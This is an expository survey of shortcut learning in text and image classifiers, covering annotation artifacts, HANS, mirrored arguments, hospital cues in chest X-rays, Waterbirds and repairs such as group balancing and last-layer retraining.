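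Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can show how much the probe adds. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in harmful and benign prompts, such as killing a person and killing a computer process. On types of XSTest prompt not used in training, the probes for four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On another collection, OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but were benign.

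Even the large advantage on XSTest doesn't show that the probes use more than word meanings. The text classifier had only 450 training prompts and no built-in information about which words have similar meanings, whereas a model's embeddings contain that information from the start. A probe at layer 0 would be a stricter comparison.

### Changing the activations

The checks so far test what a probe can read. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers can steer the model, which means changing its activations along that direction while it writes an answer. Sahoo and colleagues subtracted the average activation for one kind of reasoning from the average for another, then added the resulting direction at layer 32 on questions the model had got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly.

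This result is weaker than it looks, because random directions of the same length also produced correct answers, 31.7% on average. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well, since (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the direction has a special role, but it is also too small to rule one out. It used at most 15 questions, and the p-value could not have gone below 1/21, or 0.048.

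A clear steering effect would have shown that the model's answers depend on the direction, but not that the direction represents deduction, because changing how the model represents the number of options could also alter its answers. Steering is most informative alongside matched examples, which help establish what the direction represents.

### Probes that work on new data

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise one kind of grammatical error often worked on others, although their accuracy was about 7% to 14% higher on the kind they were trained on.

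McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers varied the situations, tone, length and language, and used a word-counting classifier to find and remove examples it could classify from single words. On six other datasets, including real medical notes and chats, the best probes on Llama 3.3 70B had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They did about as well as medium-sized language models trained or prompted for the same task, while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

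The filtering did not remove every shortcut. One probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency". GPT-4o also labeled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's particular judgments, though people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and having a language model check the uncertain cases.

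Google has used probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that prompt length was a particular problem for these probes. They hid attack requests in prompts full of harmless computer code and compared probes that combine the tokens in different ways. Harmless prompts full of code averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

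| How the probe combines tokens | Long prompts in training | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights (attention) | No | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights (attention) | Yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | No | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention in training, highest-scoring tokens in use | No | 0.0% | 43.97% |

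Averaging hides a short request in a long prompt, just as it weakened the planted words in the text contests. The second and third rows show the effect of the training data, because they use the same type of probe. The first and fourth rows show the effect of the design, because neither probe saw long prompts in training. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, and the better design achieved nearly the same result without it. But a probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long text, as the last row shows.

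Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and diverse training data to generalize broadly. The probe in the fourth row, which they selected for further experiments, still missed 42% of attack requests that a language model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to do the same job, missed 21% but cost far more to run.

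## Text inference classifiers that skip the inference

Normalization can remove capitals and line breaks, but some cues are part of a sentence's meaning. Text inference classifiers have relied on single words such as "not" and on how many words two sentences share, which was the cue in one of Singh's experiments. Deleting such words would change the task, so researchers have instead built test data in which the cue no longer indicates the label.

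Natural language inference is the task of deciding how a second sentence relates to a first. Suppose the first is "Two dogs are running through a field." The sentence "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so its label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false, so its label is neutral.

These sentences come from the instructions for SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. Online workers were given a photo caption as the first sentence and asked to write three second sentences, one for each label. MNLI used the same method with more kinds of writing.

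### Guessing the label from the second sentence

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It could not make any inference without the first sentence, but it still labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for that baseline.

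The workers' habits explain these scores. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence they added a purpose or a reason, and for a contradiction they used words like "nobody" or "sleeping". Length was also a cue, since half of the SNLI sentences with at least 12 tokens were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. The instructions may have encouraged these patterns, because the example about the dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose.

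The researchers tested how much artifacts help classifiers that read both sentences by dividing the test pairs into easy ones, which the word-counting classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three classifiers scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one MNLI test set, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. A classifier that copied the word-counter's answers would score zero on the hard pairs, so these classifiers must have learned much from comparing the sentences. Hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons too, so the gap does not measure reliance on artifacts alone.

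*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT and RoBERTa scored between 35.2% and 35.8% on MNLI test pairs with the first sentence deleted, about the same as always naming the most common label. These scores don't rule out the use of artifacts, because the models had always seen two sentences in training and may have responded to the missing one by giving the same answer every time. They could still use a word like "not" when both sentences are present, and the edits by Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT does.

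Artifacts are hard to remove from a finished dataset. If someone deleted every contradiction that contains "no", the word would indicate that a pair is *not* a contradiction. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), researchers collected pairs in three rounds, each designed to fool existing models. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentences scored 51.0% on the first round and about 42% on the other two. Artifacts were therefore weaker in the later rounds, but reading both sentences raised the score there to only about 43%.

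Text written by language models also contains artifacts. Proebsting (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write the second sentences for part of SNLI. BERT identified the label from these sentences alone with 86% to 96% accuracy. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI's second sentences scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's version. Testing on the new data would make a classifier that relies on artifacts look more reliable.

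### When every word matches

A classifier can also label a pair of sentences by comparing their words, without working out what either sentence means. If every word of the second sentence appears in the first, "entailment" is usually a good guess. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data fit this rule and 261 broke it, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

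HANS is a test set for checking whether classifiers decide that one sentence follows from another just because their words overlap. It contains 30,000 pairs made from templates, and in every pair the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The second sentence follows from the first in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Word overlap is always complete, so it gives no information about the label, just as capitals give none when every message is in capitals.

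HANS tests three versions of the rule. In the overlap pairs, the second sentence may rearrange words from the first. In the subsequence pairs, it is an unbroken stretch of the first, such as "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced". In the constituent pairs, it is also a complete grammatical unit, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". BERT scored 84% on MNLI and had the following accuracy on HANS, where guessing would give 50% in every cell.

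| Kind of pair | Second sentence follows | Second sentence does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT averaged 97.3% in the middle column and 12.0% in the last, or 54.7% overall. It scored far below chance on half of the test and slightly above chance on the whole because it answered "entailment" about 93% of the time. Three older classifiers gave that answer even more consistently.

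BERT did not always follow the rule. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but on none of the pairs that simply swapped subject and object. Other tests had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues think BERT did not learn from MNLI how this distinction affects inference. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that broke the rule, 133 had a negation in the first sentence only, and BERT could have learned to treat those as a special case.

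People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors differ from the classifiers'. Online workers averaged 76%, with nearly equal scores on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first (75%) and pairs where it doesn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

The classifier's failure was easy to repair, at least on pairs of the same kinds. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Its results were mixed on templates that the researchers left out of the added data. Before the extra training, BERT recognised every pair in which a passive first sentence implies the second. After training on added pairs in which passives never implied the second sentence, it recognised none of them, apparently because it had replaced one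 shortcut with another.

The repair helped somewhat with unfamiliar sentences. On short comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, accuracy on pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first rose from 28% to 73%. On longer comparisons, it rose only from 26% to 33%.

### Mirrored arguments

HANS holds the cue constant. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, instead made each cue appear equally often with the right and the wrong answer. They studied a task in which a classifier reads a claim and a reason and has to choose the assumption that connects them. One example has these parts:

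- claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly;
- reason: nobody is forced to use it;
- first option: rival search engines don't send their users to Google;
- second option: all rival search engines send their users to Google.

The first option is correct; the second would make the reason support the opposite claim. BERT's best result in 20 runs was 77.0%, close to the 79.8% average of people without training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT understood the arguments, because answering requires world knowledge that is not included in the task.

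Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a cue. In 66% of the training examples, exactly one option contained it, and that option was correct 65% of the time. Choosing the option with "not" and guessing otherwise would score 0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 60% on the training data. The same rule would score only 51.5% on the test data, so BERT must have used other cues as well. They found many, including "is", "do" and "are". Given only the two options, without the claim or the reason, BERT still achieved a best score of 71.2%.

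This shows that cues in the options were enough for most of BERT's score, but not that BERT relied on them when it could see the whole argument. The mirrored data is a more direct test. For every example, Niven and Kao added a copy with the same reason and options but the opposite claim, here "Google is a harmful monopoly", so the option that was wrong in the original is correct in the copy.

A classifier that uses only the options must give the same answer both times, because the options haven't changed. It is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. The same is true if it also uses the reason. Each word in the options occurs equally often in correct and incorrect ones, so its correlation with the label is zero. To do better, a classifier has to use the claim.

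Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original examples and tested it on the mirrored ones. The table gives the best run for each combination of inputs.

| What BERT could read | Original test | Mirrored test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and options | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| Reason and options | 75.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and options | 73.2% | 51.8% |
| Options only | 71.2% | 50.2% |

Given the full argument, BERT had a median score of 50.5% on the mirrored test. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that nothing BERT learned helped it respond correctly when the claim was reversed. A classifier that read the whole argument but overlooked a "not" in the claim would also score 50%.

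When the training data was mirrored as well, BERT scored above chance, but Niven and Kao attribute this to cues that combine the claim with an option. For instance, correct options might contain "not" more often when the claim does too, and mirroring does not necessarily remove that pattern.

### Language models that answer from a prompt

BERT learned its shortcuts during fine-tuning, but larger language models can do text inference from a prompt alone. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on six kinds of shortcut. Three came from HANS. For the other three, the researchers changed MNLI pairs by adding a true statement with a negation, such as "and green is not red", adding a phrase such as "red is red" five times, or rewriting the first sentence in the style of the Bible.

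Accuracy fell most on HANS's constituent pairs. The table gives the accuracy of six models on unaltered MNLI pairs with a plain prompt, and on constituent pairs whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, with three kinds of prompt.

| Model | MNLI | Constituent, plain prompt | Constituent, three examples | Constituent, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
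| Gemini Pro | 76.2% | 47.2% | 30.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 40.2% | 9.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 34.9% | 1.6% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 0.8% | 12.1% | 41.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% | 58.4% |

With three examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61.7% on MNLI, 52.4 points higher than on constituent pairs. Llama 2 70B, also given three examples, correctly classified 99.6% of the constituent pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, but only 1.6% of those in which it doesn't. Its average was 50.6%, close to chance, because it nearly always answered "entailment".

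Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason step by step. The Llama 2 scores fit this conclusion when the prompt contained examples, but with a plain prompt the 70B model did much better than the 13B model on constituent pairs. Reasoning step by step helped GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B compared with a plain prompt.

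GPT-4 handled the HANS pairs well, but the added negations lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. It answered "contradiction" more often, although the added statement was true and should not have changed the label. The same kind of addition lowered its accuracy on sentiment only from 93.0% to 90.2%. Si and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3 also suggested that models classify sentiment more readily than other properties.

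Developers have largely stopped reporting text inference scores. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that GPT-3's was the only release paper for a large language model that included such a test. The tests are still useful. The paper also found that they distinguish well between models and that some still leave room for improvement.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured a related weakness in newer models on a different task, answering questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not". They gave negation too little weight, whereas GPT-4 gave the added negations too much.

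*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a modern counterpart to hiding the first sentence. To find multiple-choice questions with shortcuts, the tool has three strong language models answer from the options alone and takes a majority vote. It also considers how the models reached their answer, so a correct answer alone doesn't count as a shortcut. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), successive versions of GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts on difficult science questions, but still used them 13% to 37% of the time. Claude Opus improved up to version 4.7 and then got worse in 4.8. These results don't show how current models would score on HANS or on pairs with added negations.

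### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A generative classifier chooses the label under which the text is most probable, while an ordinary, or discriminative, classifier estimates the label directly from the text. Li, Kumar and Pathak reported that a generative classifier did better than a discriminative one on the online comments that were hardest to classify. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a study from Amazon.

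A generative model with exactly the right probabilities would, by Bayes' rule, give the same answers as a perfect discriminative classifier. In both, a cue that matches the label 90% of the time would change the odds by a factor of 9. Any difference between the two approaches has to come from how imperfect models learn.

Kasa and colleagues first compared two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data with one intended feature, one cue that matched the label 90% of the time, and random noise. The discriminative network relied mostly on the intended feature. The generative network relied more on the cue, and its accuracy fell almost to chance as the researchers added noise, because it had to model the noise too.

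This comparison may be unfair to generative classifiers in general, because a more flexible one might have done better. Within each class, the cue had two clusters of values, one for the 90% of examples where it matched the label and one for the rest. The generative network described each input with a single bell curve, which cannot represent two clusters.

The researchers then used real text. They had Claude rewrite film reviews from SST-2, putting most positive ones into Gen Z slang and most negative ones into Shakespearean English. At the strongest setting, style matched sentiment in 90% of the training reviews. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of style and sentiment was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2.

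Both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, probably measured on data in which style still usually matched sentiment. If styles had been random, each combination of style and sentiment would have made up about a quarter of the reviews, and a classifier that got almost every review in one combination wrong could not have scored much above 75%. A classifier that followed style alone would score 90% on data like the training set and zero on the mismatched reviews, which is close to the GPT-2 result.

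The last test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people correlate with the label "toxic". The table gives accuracy on the group with the worst results.

| Classifier | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (discriminative) | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, fully generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
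| GPT-2, label after the text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The small model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 of 0.833 are the scores it would get by calling every comment harmless. Its 0.0% on the hardest group, which Kasa and colleagues describe as a complete failure, is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. The comparisons at the other sizes are more informative, and the fully generative model did worse than BERT in all three.

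The classifier in the last row also learns to predict every token, but the label comes after the text. It can therefore choose a label in one step, without calculating how probable the whole text is under each label. At two sizes it did better than BERT. This suggests that adding up evidence over the whole text may cause the problem, especially with a cue like style that affects many tokens. But BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and pretraining, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of the generative method. Given these results and those of Li, Kumar and Pathak, there is no good reason to expect either kind of classifier to avoid shortcuts in general.

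### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Gururangan's, McCoy's and Niven's teams all had to work out what the shortcut might be. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, UNMASK, automates that step. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. UNMASK then runs this code on the data and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

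Next, UNMASK looks at examples where a pattern points to the wrong label. If the classifier gives that label unusually often, GPT-4o edits the pattern out, and a different language model checks that the correct label has not changed. The pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's confidence then drops. On MNLI, UNMASK rediscovered word overlap and negation without hints.

The confirmed patterns can also help repair a classifier. The most successful method for MNLI trains the main classifier together with a small model whose only input is the patterns, so training rewards the main classifier less for learning them. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, though the result varied considerably between runs. RoBERTa's accuracy started much higher and rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. These gains are far smaller than the gain from adding HANS-like pairs, but the method doesn't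 require knowing in advance what the test contains.

On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form balanced groups of comments and retrained only the last layer of BERT. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% earlier researchers achieved with human-labeled groups.

In sentiment analysis, UNMASK found words strongly associated with a label, but none of the 13 it could test passed the editing step. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right outcome, because words like "wonderful" express the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they probably replaced one such word with another. The result therefore doesn't mean that the classifier ignored these words.

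UNMASK can find only patterns that can be expressed in a short piece of code, such as full capitals, line breaks and sentence length. Topic and tone are harder to express this way. When several patterns occur in the same example, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate each one's importance. A check of 100 edits that the second language model had accepted also found that six had changed the correct label.

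## Image classifiers that read background, colour and hospital marks

Colour can be a surface cue in pictures, as letter case is in text. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used colour as a cue in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This experiment is the closest visual counterpart to the experiments with capital letters.

### Red and green digits

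The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5. Pezeshki and colleagues later tested spectral decoupling on the same task. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. Its colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data.

In the two-feature model, γ is 0.5, ρ_train is about 0.7 and ρ_test is −0.8, so a network should follow colour and score 10% on the test data.

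| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a classifier that follows colour | 85% | 10% |
| Network with ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Same training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network scored far below chance on the test, though not quite as low as predicted. If it was right on nearly all the digits whose colour matched the label, it was right on about 8% of the others. That would mean it followed colour about 92% of the time when colour was misleading. With random colours, the same network would score about 54%. Pezeshki and colleagues' network scored 23.7% on this task after ordinary training, so the exact score depends on the details of training.

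Converting the digits to grey works for the same reason as converting text to lowercase, but the developer has to know that colour is the cue. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that needs only training data from several sources. It depends on the cue being more reliable in some sources than in others. The best weight for colour, by Alavi's formula ln(p/(1 − p)), is 1.39 in the first part of the training data and 2.20 in the second, so no single weight suits both. The best weight for shape is 1.10 in both parts.

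The method, invariant risk minimization, therefore penalises a classifier if scaling all its scores up or down would reduce the loss in either part. A classifier that uses colour needs larger scores in one part and smaller scores in the other, so it incurs the penalty. The penalty raised test accuracy to 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% for grey digits. But if colour had been right 85% of the time in both parts, it would have been as stable as shape, and the penalty would not have reduced the network's use of it.

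### Cows on grass and animals at new locations

The best-known natural example of a shortcut is probably a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Arjovsky and colleagues present it as a thought experiment about cows in pastures and camels in deserts. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs with the labels a commercial service gave them. "Cow" was the top label for a cow in a pasture but not among the top five for cows on a beach. Three photographs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

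Beery and colleagues measured the effect of background using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The background at each location hardly changes, and each location has its own mix of species, so the background is a cue to the species. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same locations and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region.

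| What the network saw | Accuracy at familiar locations | Accuracy at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Only the area around the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% |

If the 15 classes were equally common, guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Some animals appear more often than others, so always naming the most common one would do better, but 59.0% is still far above chance. Cropping the pictures removed most of the background and cut the drop in accuracy from 22 points to 11. Some of that improvement may come from the animals filling more of the picture. About half of the drop remained, so the background is probably not the only cause. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations.

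### Pneumonia detectors that recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained networks on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and used Indiana's images only for testing. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

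| Training images | NIH and Mount Sinai together | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading because recognising the hospital is enough to score well on the mixed images. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with only 20% of the other images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861 without looking for pneumonia.

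That cue is useless within a single hospital, where the same network scored 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. It did at least as well in Indiana, so the drop from 0.931 mostly reflects the loss of the easy comparison between hospitals. The Indiana result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Networks could also distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its ward images without error, so a detector used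 in a single hospital can have the same problem.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They varied each hospital's share of the cases but kept the overall rate at 5%. The third column below gives the AUROC, calculated from the rates, of predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone.

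| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the familiar hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at the familiar hospitals and tended to fall in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. Even in the most extreme case, the score in Indiana was 0.641, so the network could still detect pneumonia to some extent.

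### Chest drains

Medical treatment can also leave a cue in the image. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is often easier to see than the collapse. A detector that relies on drains would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier network from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without.

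Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They left its image network unchanged and trained 17 probes at successive depths. The final probe detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. The researchers consider this a sign of shortcut learning, but the evidence is weak. They seem to have calculated each score within one group. If so, a probe that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups, because the presence of a drain does not vary within a group.

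The probes' confidence rose sharply in the later layers for images of collapsed lungs, which Pedersen and colleagues interpret as a sign of a small, localised cue such as a drain. But it rose whether or not the image contained a drain, so the probes may have been detecting the disease. The drain labels were also unreliable. A program produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and it missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

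General-purpose models can use similar cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, was one of the main concepts a large model used to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Hospital images rarely come with a label for every cue, so researchers often test fixes on artificial images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting bird photographs onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird.

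| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of these pictures correctly but get every mismatched one wrong. Average accuracy barely reflects this kind of failure, because missing 40% of the waterbirds on land lowers it by only half a point. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

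If only the proportions of the four groups change, overall accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy, because it is a weighted average of the four group accuracies. This network would therefore score at least 60% on any mix of the groups. When the researchers stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, so that network could score far below chance on a different mix.

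A low worst-group score can reflect unequal class sizes as well as reliance on the background. About 77% of the training birds are landbirds, which favours the answer "landbird" when a network's prediction is uncertain, whatever the background. For waterbirds on land, the background also favours this wrong answer.

### Balancing the groups

If all four groups are equally common in training, the background no longer predicts the bird. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried two ways of balancing the groups in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 pictures in Waterbirds. Reweighting keeps all the pictures but draws those from smaller groups more often.

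They also tested group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight to the groups that currently have the highest loss. All three methods need a group label for every training example. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. In MNLI the cue is negation, and in CivilComments it is a mention of a demographic group.

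| Dataset | Ordinary training | Subsampling | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| MNLI | 67.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 69.9% |

Subsampling throws away most of the data, but it did about as well as group DRO except on MNLI, and it was much faster. Reweighting shows the network the same few rare examples repeatedly, and in an artificial task its worst-group accuracy got worse when training went on too long. Sagawa and colleagues found a related problem with group DRO. A network can fit every training picture almost perfectly, which leaves no high-loss group for the method to work on. On CelebA, group DRO had no effect on worst-group accuracy (41.1%) until they used stronger regularization or stopped training early. With early stopping, worst-group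 accuracy reached 88.3%.

Ordinary training did surprisingly well on Waterbirds in this comparison, with a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% against 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on separate validation data, which had to have group labels. Group labels made more difference in choosing a network than in training it. When the team chose by average accuracy instead, the mean worst-group score over the four datasets fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for ordinary training and from 78.8% to 68.4% for subsampling.

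### Retraining only the last layer

Another repair needs group labels for only a small set of examples. The last layer of a typical image network is a linear classifier that weights the features extracted by the earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks as usual, discarded the last layer and fitted a new one on a small held-out set with groups of equal size.

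| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight the groups as in the training data, where the cue is still useful.

This repair works only if the earlier layers still encode the intended feature. For example, a new last layer could reduce the weight of the cue S in the earlier score 4S + Z, but it couldn't help if the features contained no information about Z.

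Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey to check whether the networks still encoded the bird. A network trained on pictures whose background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but about 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds without backgrounds scored 95.5%. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have learned a lot about birds before training on Waterbirds.

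The researchers therefore also used artificial pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a more complex image. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network was wrong on every picture in the worst group. A new linear classifier could still recover the lower image well if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, recovery was nearly as good as possible in all three cases. So a network that always follows the cue may still have learned the intended feature.

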